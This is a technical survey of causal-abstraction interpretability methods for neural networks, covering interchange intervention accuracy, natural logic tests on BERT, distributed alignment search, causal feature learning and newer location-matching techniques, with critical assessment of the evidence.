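A high-level model can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. Take a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers using three hidden units, where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero:

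$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = x_1 + x_2,\quad y = \tfrac12(h_1+h_2+h_3).$$

A natural summary is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ record which number is larger, and the network then outputs that number. Take $(2,5)$ as the base input and $(9,1)$ as the source, and replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their source values, 8 and 0. The summary predicts an output of 2, because the first number should now count as larger. The network outputs $\tfrac12(8+0+7) = 7.5$, because the hidden units store the size of the difference and the output depends on it. Geiger and colleagues present this summary as a constructive abstraction in their later theory paper, but it is correct only for interventions on the inputs.

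### What a score of 80 percent means

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model on every pair. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a score for partial success, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big\}\Big].$$

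Here $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base input $b$ with the activation at $L$ taken from source input $s$, and $H_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

An IIA of 80 percent means that the prediction was right for four fifths of the pairs tested. How good that is depends on how often a swap should change the output. In the addition example, two random inputs have the same value of $a+b$ 6.7 percent of the time, so swapping a location that the network ignores would give an IIA of 6.7 percent. For a variable that is true half the time, swapping an ignored location would give at least 50 percent. The 2021 study therefore emphasized "impactful" pairs, where the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output.

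An IIA of 80 percent also does not mean that the high-level model holds for 80 percent of inputs. Suppose we test every pair among 1,000 inputs. If every swap works within a set of 894 inputs and every other swap fails, the IIA is 80 percent. The IIA is also 80 percent if a random fifth of all swaps fail, but then the largest set of inputs within which every swap works has only about 20 members. The same score can therefore come from a high-level model that is right about most inputs or from one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

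### Finding the inputs on which a summary holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, have a method for telling these cases apart. It develops an idea from the 2021 study, which looked for the largest set of examples on which the high-level model was an exact abstraction. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
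2. Find a location that might store the high-level variable.
3. Link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted outputs. Then search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a GPT-2 small model they had trained to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and each $o$ is true half the time. They tested one location in layer 7 as the place where the model stores the final answer, and found an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78.

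The method sorted the inputs into two groups. In one, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so the answer was $o_3$. In the other, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true, so the answer was true. Swaps within each group worked, but swaps between groups often failed. Li and colleagues concluded that the location stores $o_3$, not the final answer.

A short calculation supports this. If the location stored exactly $o_3$, all swaps within a group would match the prediction, and so would half the swaps between groups. Since $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true a quarter of the time, the expected IIA is

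$$\tfrac{10}{16} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{6}{16} \approx 0.81.$$

A location can therefore score about 80 percent for a variable it does not store. Li and colleagues repeated the method on $o_1 \wedge o_2$ and found where the model stores $o_1$. From this they inferred that the model computes the formula as written, not the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$.

They also applied the method to a language model that reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of pairs of inputs passed in both directions. The successful group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier then used the model's internal features to pick out such inputs from new examples, and the IIA among those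 inputs was 98 percent. Other researchers had already found by hand that the positional explanation fails in the middle of the list, so this result confirms that the method can find a real boundary.

The last experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the part of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. In those cases the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would count as correct. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the activation represents English or Spanish. Li and colleagues conclude that it does not represent language in general.

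The method also needs a task and a candidate high-level variable to start from, and Li and colleagues mostly tested one variable at a time. But it lets researchers state where a high-level model applies, and they can use the classifier to check that the boundary doesn't just come from picking the successful cases after seeing the results.

### Features spread over many neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns separate neurons to separate variables, but networks often spread several variables across the same neurons. Suppose a network represents two numbers, $p$ and $q$, using neurons with activations $h_1 = p+q$ and $h_2 = p-q$. The base values are $p=1$ and $q=2$, so the activations are $(3,-1)$. The source values are $p=5$ and $q=7$, which give $(12,-2)$.

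Patching only $h_1$ produces $(12,-1)$, which corresponds to $p=5.5$ and $q=6.5$, so neither number has its base or source value. To change $p$ alone, the researcher has to convert the activations to $p$ and $q$, replace $p$ with 5, and convert back, which gives $(7,3)$. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. Their paper *Causal Abstraction*, circulated in 2023 and published in 2025, extends the theory of causal abstraction to cover it.

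The extension was necessary because a do-operation replaces a variable's whole value with a constant. Here the new activations depend partly on the old ones, because $q$ still comes from them. Similarly, changing a number's tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397 but 512 into 592.

Geiger and colleagues show that such partial edits can still behave like ordinary interventions if they follow two rules. Edits to different features must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same feature must override the first. We can then treat each feature as a variable, even though no single neuron corresponds to it. The conversion between neurons and features must also be reversible. A sparse autoencoder meets that condition only if it reconstructs the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Finding the right conversion is a separate problem, which researchers usually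 approach by learning an alignment map from data.

### A common framework

The 2025 paper also describes many existing methods as tests of causal abstraction, most of them with a very small high-level model:

| Method | High-level variables | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis by patching | input, mediator, output | whether the whole effect passes through the mediator |
| Ablation | input, output, and whether the component is ablated | whether ablation causes the expected loss |
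| Circuit analysis | input, output, and whether everything outside the circuit is ablated | whether the circuit preserves the behaviour |
| Causal scrubbing | input, output, and whether the activations are resampled | whether the permitted swaps preserve performance |
| Activation steering | depends on the hypothesis | whether adding a vector to an activation has the intended effect |

In causal abstraction, path patching is an interchange intervention whose source values come from other interchange interventions. Measures such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the logit difference and KL divergence differ in how they compare two outputs, which interventions they cover and how they combine the results.

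For the most part, the unified framework provides a common notation and does not yield new predictions. For ablation, the high-level model includes a rule for what the network outputs once the component is gone, and this rule describes the loss the researcher expects. Someone could write the rule after seeing the result, and then any result would fit. The prediction of 12 in the addition example comes from a specific hypothesis about how the network adds, and researchers were testing such hypotheses before the framework existed. The theory of distributed interventions also came after a method that already used them.

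The notation does clarify some differences between methods. Causal scrubbing uses a detailed high-level model to choose which activations to swap, but never intervenes on that model, so it does not test whether the model and the network respond to interventions in the same way. If an activation has the same value on every input, an interchange intervention on it changes nothing, but steering, which adds a vector to the activation, may still change the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore warn that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

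### What it is for a system to compute something

Philosophers of mind have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. One answer is that we can match the system's successive states to the steps of the computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because with a suitable matching even a rock would carry out practically any computation.

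Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements a computation when the algorithm, written as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system. The match has to hold under interventions as well as during a single run. Someone could pair a rock's states over one afternoon with the steps of adding 1, 2 and 3. But to show that the rock adds, they would also need a change to the rock that corresponds to setting $S$, the sum of the first two numbers, to 9, and that change would have to leave the rock in the state that stands for 12.

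This leaves the question of which matchings to allow, since a complicated enough rule might still make an algorithm fit a system that doesn't implement it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the best way to approach such questions is through generalization and prediction. An algorithm that describes how a network works should predict the results of interventions on inputs the researcher did not use to find the match.

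## Natural logic and semantics as high-level models

A researcher has to propose an algorithm before testing whether it is an abstraction of a network. For networks that process language, the first proposals came from semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning. Most formal theories of meaning are compositional, which means they derive the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and the way they combine. These derivations have intermediate results that a researcher can look for inside a network.

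### Inference by substitution

Natural logic is a theory of inference that works directly on ordinary sentences, without first translating them into logical formulas. *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2007) traces it back to Aristotle and the medieval logicians. Its main rule is substitution. Everyone who dances moves, so "dance" entails "move", and "Maria danced" entails "Maria moved". Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Maria did not move" entails "Maria did not dance", but not the other way around.

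A position in a sentence is upward monotone if a more general term can replace the one there without making a true sentence false. It is downward monotone if a more specific term can. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, list the pattern for each English quantifier:

| Quantifier | First position ("cats") | Second position ("run") |
|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward |
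| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| not every | upward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |

Reversals of entailment combine like minus signs, so two reversals cancel. "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food", because "without" reverses the direction and "no" reverses it back. A program can therefore work out the direction at every word by marking the whole sentence with a plus, moving down the parse tree towards the words, and flipping the sign wherever an expression reverses entailment. Van Benthem proposed this procedure in 1986, and Víctor Sánchez-Valencia developed it in 1991.

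Monotonicity alone doesn't cover contradiction. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) added relations such as exclusion, which holds between "cat" and "dog". Its model breaks an inference into single edits, assigns a relation to each edit, works out what that relation becomes in its context, and joins the results. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) builds natural logic into a network instead of looking for it there. One of its examples compares "All animals outside are eating" with "All cats outside are playing". Changing "animals" to "cats" after "all" gives an entailment, and changing "eating" to "playing" gives an exclusion. Joined, these relations make the two sentences incompatible, assuming there are cats outside.

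Nobody had shown that people reason this way. Van Benthem was "not entirely happy" with the calculus because it needs a detailed parse of the sentence, which is more analysis than everyday reasoning seems to involve.

### Looking for one variable in BERT

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether networks trained on this task learn how "not" reverses entailment. They built a dataset, MoNLI, by replacing one noun in sentences from SNLI, a standard training set, with a more general or more specific noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the same pair in the opposite order is neutral.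 Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain a "not" that applies to the replaced noun.

One of the networks they tested was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. After training on SNLI, it scored 94.4 percent on the examples without "not" and 2.2 percent on those with it. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so BERT was almost always giving the answer that would be right without the "not". SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, but adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the result.

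Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on some of the negated examples and tested it on others with different nouns. Its score rose to 90.0 percent, and its SNLI score barely changed. But a simple model that ignores word order scored 95.5 percent on the same test, although its SNLI score fell sharply. Every example in the extra training contained "not", so a model could succeed just by always reversing the relation between the nouns. Geiger and colleagues themselves considered good scores weak evidence about internal steps, so they looked inside BERT for this algorithm:

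1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the two nouns, which records whether the first is more specific or more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

The search for where BERT might store *lexrel* covered 36 places, which were all 12 layers at each of the two nouns and at the marker that opens the input. Probes could read the relation at 34 of them, but a probe cannot show which of those places BERT uses.

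For the causal test they chose layer 3 at the second sentence's noun, which had looked most promising in a partial search. They copied the vector at that location between every pair of examples, making about 7 million swaps. If the vector stores *lexrel*, the answer should change exactly when the two examples have different relations. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap worked, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Together these groups make up about 9 percent of the dataset.

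Geiger and colleagues calculated that if swaps affected the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$. That baseline is easy to beat, because a swap that does nothing can also count as a success. Still, the groups included many swaps that changed the answer as predicted, so the location does affect the answer in the right way for some examples. But the largest group covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so it is evidence about a few families of words, not a general rule. The search may also have missed larger groups, and BERT could store the relation in different places for different inputs. The conclusion that BERT "at least partially embeds" the theory is fair if the emphasis is on "partially".

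### A tree of variables

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues that introduced the three-digit addition example also tested a much richer part of natural logic. Its dataset, MQNLI, has two quantifiers per sentence, along with negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails "Some baker does not admit no idea". To label each example, a program matches the corresponding words of the two sentences, finds the relation for each pair, and then works up a tree from words to phrases to whole sentences.

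Each node in the tree gives a prediction about how changing the relation there affects the answer. Suppose the base input pairs "Some baker eats some sweet bread" with "Some baker eats some bread". The first sentence entails the second because "sweet bread" is more specific than "bread". A source input with these two phrases in the opposite order has the opposite relation at that node, so copying that relation into the base should change the answer from entailment to neutral. If both base sentences had "no" instead of "some" before the bread, copying the same relation should change the answer from neutral to entailment.

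BERT reached 88.5 percent accuracy on new examples, while a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, reached only 46.3 percent. The researchers then tested the tree one node at a time. Testing every location would have taken too long, so for each node they mostly tried the positions of the words in the relevant phrases, plus the marker tokens, in 11 of BERT's 12 layers. At each location they made a million swaps among 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap worked and at least one changed the answer.

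The theory held on a substantial group of examples in BERT for almost every node, but the groups were much smaller in the LSTM. The best location for the relation between the object noun phrases, such as "sweet bread" and "bread", was layer 4 at the adjective in the first sentence. The swaps were far more selective than probes, which found the same relation almost everywhere.

However, BERT's training data also included pairs of phrases labelled with the relation the theory assigns to them, and without these pairs its accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn something like the theory's steps when its training includes the theory's intermediate answers. It provides much less evidence about whether networks learn those steps without being trained on those answers. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences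 for Neural NLI*, found that popular NLI models contained only weak information about whether a context is upward or downward monotone, and that extra training on monotonicity strengthened it.

Testing each node separately also doesn't show whether BERT connects the nodes as the tree does. A network can solve MQNLI without following the theory at the location a researcher has chosen. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a BERT model trained on additional examples had excellent task accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy. Training BERT on the swaps made both scores nearly perfect, provided the chosen location was in layer 6 or later.

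### Why semantics suited the method

A semantic theory names its intermediate variables and specifies how each one affects the answer, so it predicts the exact result of every swap. Researchers could also generate as many examples as they needed and derive the labels from the theory. Thomas Icard worked on both natural logic and causal models. He wrote the survey of monotonicity with Moss, showed in 2017 how to treat an algorithm as a causal model, and co-wrote the 2021 study.

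But a program that labels the data correctly may not describe how a network labels it. Another simple way to solve MoNLI is to swap the two nouns if the sentences contain "not", and then compare the nouns. This always gives the same answers as the algorithm above, but its intermediate variable already accounts for the "not".

Swaps can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the base input has no "not", the source input has one, and the first noun is the more specific one in both. The original algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing, since *lexrel* is the same in both inputs. Under the alternative, the variable has opposite values in the two inputs, so the answer should change. Geiger and colleagues scored their swaps only against their own algorithm. If a study tests only one theory, a partial success counts in that theory's favour even if a rival would have fit better. Searching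 only the locations that the theory makes plausible adds to this bias, because a network that works differently may store its intermediate results elsewhere.

### Adding months

Hypotheses in more recent studies often come from earlier findings about networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, and that small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) use periodic functions. These findings suggested that Llama would answer by moving six places around a circle of twelve months.

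The model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Both procedures give the same answer to every question, so Feucht and colleagues had to compare them by intervening on the model's activations. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to swap. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately with over 95 percent accuracy. Just after it, their accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. A circular representation of the answer did not reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25.

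The clearest evidence comes from sums that lead to the same month. On a circle of twelve, 3 and 15 are the same point, and both mean March. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a months question into an addition problem, Llama output different numbers for sums of 3 and 15. It produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never output a month. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because sums of months are too small to need a hundreds digit. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a months question, produced the predicted month about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly.

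The new hypothesis also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, but the copied activation can still produce 30, the correct sum. Interventions that used months questions Llama had answered incorrectly produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases the error came from converting the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer 18 MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86 percent. They have not worked out how the model turns a sum into a month, and they studied only one model and questions that count forwards. But their account of the addition step is well supported, and it shows that a structure in a network's representations,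 such as a circle, need not be the structure of its computation.

### Negation in large language models

Two other studies from 2026 examined how language models answer questions that contain "not", without starting from natural logic. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues asked whether models handle a phrase such as "not gas" by suppressing ideas related to gas or by building a representation of the whole phrase that favours liquids and solids. They found both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the second was more prominent. The models still often gave wrong answers because attention in late layers promoted simple shortcuts.

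*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by Yoon, Lim and colleagues, presents a benchmark on which recent models repeated the answer to the un-negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model handles negation correctly, some components suppress "Madrid" while promoting a favoured alternative such as "Paris". Neither study describes a variable like *lexrel* that "not" reverses. Natural logic is a theory of inference between sentences and doesn't predict which city a model should name, so these studies don't refute it.

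Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, did study inference, and they kept one idea from natural logic. Given a statement and a claim, let $m$ be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Let $p_s$ and $p_c$ be 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their high-level model computes

$$r = m \times p_s \times p_c,$$

and answers "true" if $r$ is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but leaves "John visited PlaceB" unknown.

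This was tested on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, two of the three models (out of seven) that had passed a behavioural test. When the events matched, swapping the product $p_s \times p_c$ gave the predicted answer in over 99 percent of cases. In that setting, however, the product always agrees with the answer, so the swapped vector could just store "true" or "false". When the source input described two different events but had the same product as the base, the swap should have left the answer unchanged, but it did so in only 0.1 to 13.5 percent of cases. The high-level model defines the product for any two events, but these networks may compute it only when the events match, or store it differently when they don't.

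On this evidence, natural logic remains a source of ideas for individual variables, but even those variables hold only in some contexts. The tree-shaped theory had its best results in a BERT model trained on the theory's own labels, and Doan and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete version of it. Researchers mainly used it as a test case in which they knew the variables in advance. A large language model can also reuse a mechanism it learned for something else, as Llama does when it adds months, and a theory written for a single task gives researchers no reason to look for such a mechanism.

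## Learning where a variable is encoded

After proposing a high-level variable, a researcher still has to find where the network stores it. The researchers who studied negation in BERT copied whole vectors at a location they had picked after a partial search. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Feucht and colleagues used to study how Llama adds months, instead learns which part of a vector to swap. An older method, causal feature learning, starts without a proposed variable and constructs one from data.

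### Grouping images by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) ask which feature of an image causes a behaviour, such as a person's response or a neuron's firing. The cause is rarely a single pixel, so they group all images that have the same effect on the behaviour and treat the group an image belongs to as one causal variable.

In their main example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor, present half the time, puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely, so vertical bars predict the behaviour without causing it. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the hidden factor is present:

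| Bars in the image | Probability when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter chooses the image |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Choosing the image does not change the hidden factor, which is still present half the time. Records of natural images therefore give four groups, while experiments give only two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

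The causal coarsening theorem states that, outside a set of models with measure zero, images with the same natural probability also have the same effect. In that case, a researcher may need to merge groups found in existing records after running experiments, but never needs to split them. The researcher can therefore sort the images using those records and test one image from each group, which here means four images regardless of the total.

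An exception arises if the hidden factor also adds 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both have a natural probability of 0.5, although their effects differ. Testing one image from this group would mislabel half of it. Chalupka and colleagues note that the theorem is closely related to the causal faithfulness assumption, which also rules out exact coincidences. With limited data, a near coincidence could cause the same mistake.

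*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) overstates the theorem by describing it as showing that observational data are almost always enough to learn the causal groups. In the example, reducing the four groups to two requires experiments.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on simulated images of this kind. They trained a small network to predict an image's causal group, then used it to find small edits that should move an image into the other group. Almost 40 percent of the first edits failed. The researchers added the edited images and their true effects to the training data, and after 20 rounds only about 6 percent of edits failed. The final edits added or removed horizontal bars and ignored the vertical ones. The network therefore had to learn from interventions, as well as learn to label natural images correctly, to identify the cause.

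Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) extended the method in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* to cases where nobody has specified the behaviour either. They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. Horizontal bars usually produced a pulse in half the neurons, and vertical bars usually produced a rhythm in the same half. The other neurons sometimes had a rhythm unrelated to the image. The method recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Ordinary clustering would also have separated responses by the unrelated rhythm, but this method did not.

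The climate model with an El Niño state came from the same approach, in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016). The paper used only observational probabilities, so experiments might show that some of its groups should be merged.

### Learning a rotation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to fix two weaknesses in earlier tests of causal abstraction. Researchers had to try candidate locations one by one, and they assumed that each variable had its own neurons. That assumption fails when neurons store $p+q$ and $p-q$, as in the earlier example. DAS starts with a high-level model and learns how to convert such activations into separate variables.

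Take two neurons with base activations $(1,3)$ and source activations $(5,3)$, and suppose the network stores a variable as their sum. The direction of the sum is $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Swapping only the part of the activation along $u$ gives

$$h' = h_b + u\,u^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = (1,3) + \tfrac12\cdot 4\cdot(1,1) = (3,5).$$

The new sum is 8, as in the source, while the second neuron still exceeds the first by 2, as in the base. Patching only the first neuron would give $(5,3)$. That also has the right sum, but it changes the difference from 2 to −2, so it would overwrite any other variable stored in the difference.

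With more neurons, DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix $R$, swaps $k$ of the resulting coordinates, and multiplies by $R^{-1}$ to rotate back. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a location in the network and a value of $k$.
2. Draw a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Run the high-level model on $b$ with the variable set to its value on $s$, which gives a predicted output $H(b,s)$.
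3. Run the network on both inputs, swap the $k$ rotated coordinates, and complete the base run to get an output $N_R(b,s)$.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss
$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_R(b,s),\,H(b,s)\big),$$
where the cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted output.
5. Repeat with more pairs, then calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

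The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

### First results

In one test, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C). Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to do this perfectly and hypothesized that the networks check each pair for equality and then compare the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole neurons lowered the IIA to 0.73, and a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons found nothing better than 0.60. That search was not thorough, since it missed the assignment that scored 0.73. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs.

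Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation within the part of the activation that stored the first pair's equality, to test whether the first object's identity could be found there. The rotation scored about 0.5, which is chance, so the network appears to store the equality itself there.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. After training on MoNLI, BERT solved the task perfectly, and DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 for two variables together, one for whether the sentences contain "not" and one, *lexrel*, for the relation between the two nouns. But a second rotation within the *lexrel* subspace isolated a noun's identity with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT therefore seems to store the two nouns there, and later layers can compute the relation from them, so a perfect score for *lexrel* does not show that BERT has already computed it.

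The comparison with searching over neurons is less useful for BERT. The nine scores the paper lists for that search are identical to the ones it lists for the equality task, probably because of a copying error.

### What DAS borrowed

DAS took little from causal feature learning. The 2023 DAS paper cites Chalupka and colleagues once, in a list of theories of causal abstraction, and the two groups share no authors. They are indirectly linked through Frederick Eberhardt, who worked on causal feature learning and co-wrote *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, one of the papers behind the graded measure of abstraction that DAS uses.

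The idea that a variable need not have its own neurons came from connectionism, a school of cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks. Geiger and colleagues credit books from 1986 by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their group, especially a chapter in which Paul Smolensky proposed describing a network's activity in coordinates that do not line up with individual neurons. The loss came from the Stanford group's earlier work, which adjusted a network's weights so that it matched a high-level model under swaps. DAS uses the same kind of loss to change only the rotation.

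In their later theory paper, Geiger and colleagues count the image study by Chalupka and colleagues among the uses of causal abstraction on deep learning models. This classification is reasonable, but they made it after the fact, so it isn't evidence of influence. Causal feature learning has its own roots in computational mechanics, a theory that groups a system's states by what they predict.

Causal feature learning differs from DAS mainly in that it learns a variable from its effects, while DAS is given the variable and learns where it is encoded. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) presents a method that, like causal feature learning, constructs the variable, and that includes the groups of Chalupka and colleagues as a special case.

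Causal feature learning could not simply replace DAS inside a network. If a researcher grouped all the states of BERT after some layer by their effect on the answer, the groups would be the possible answers, because the answer depends only on that state. The method would not separate "not" from the relation between the nouns. DAS can separate them, but only because someone proposed both variables.

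### Scaling up to Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose $k$, the number of coordinates to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which gives rotated coordinate $i$ a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new coordinate is $m_i$ times the source value plus $1-m_i$ times the base value. Training learns the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ along with the rotation. Meanwhile $\beta$ shrinks, so that by the end the method swaps the coordinates between the boundaries completely and leaves the others alone.

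They applied it to Alpaca, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| What the high-level model stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
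|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the two limits as a single value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two fit much better, especially compared with random rotations. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates. This comparison of rival models is better evidence than a high score for a single hypothesis.

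The learned rotation also worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues trained one on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49, and it scored 0.95 on prompts with the range 2.51 to 5.51. Another scored 0.83 when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". In a network with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to zero in every test in a new setting. The transfer results are more convincing than the original scores because a rotation that exploits chance structure should not carry over.

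### Matching locations by their effects

Training a rotation at every candidate location takes a long time in a large model. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) chooses locations without gradient descent. It records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each candidate location in the network. This gives every variable and location an effect signature.

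An optimal transport algorithm then matches the two sets. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute among the locations, and the penalty for assigning weight to a location is larger if its signature is less like the variable's. The algorithm looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. PLOT then uses separate pairs to choose how many locations to patch and how strongly. It can first match whole layers and then repeat the process within the best ones.

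On the equality task, PLOT scored 0.993 and took about 4 seconds, compared with 0.997 and 184 seconds for DAS. PLOT patched individual neurons without any rotation, so the low scores for neurons in the original DAS study do not show that this task requires one. However, PLOT is more flexible than an ordinary swap because it can combine neurons from several layers and scale the change in each.

Chang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. They looked for the position of the correct option and for its label:

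| Method | IIA for position | IIA for label | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT alone | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| PLOT to choose layers, then DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |

PLOT alone, which here used the directions in which activations vary most, did better than DAS on the label but much worse on the position. Using PLOT to decide where to run DAS looks like the best compromise, since it took a twentieth of the time and scored only about two points lower.

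### Programs in place of high-level models

DAS and PLOT both need a high-level model that a computer can run to predict the result of every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the training uses only those predictions. They ask the researcher to write a shorter specification instead, called a semantic program, which lists the answers that the variable can produce and gives a rule for which one should result from a swap.

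One of their prompts states that coconuts are brown, then asks what color they are. The options are labeled X, C, P and A, and brown is second, so the answer is C. The program lists the labels in order, and its rule is that the base should take on the source's position. If the correct option in the source question is fourth, the swap should change the base's answer from C to A. The training target takes the network's own probabilities for the source question's four labels and assigns them to the base's labels by position. Training then learns a subspace much as DAS does, using randomly paired questions without their correct answers.

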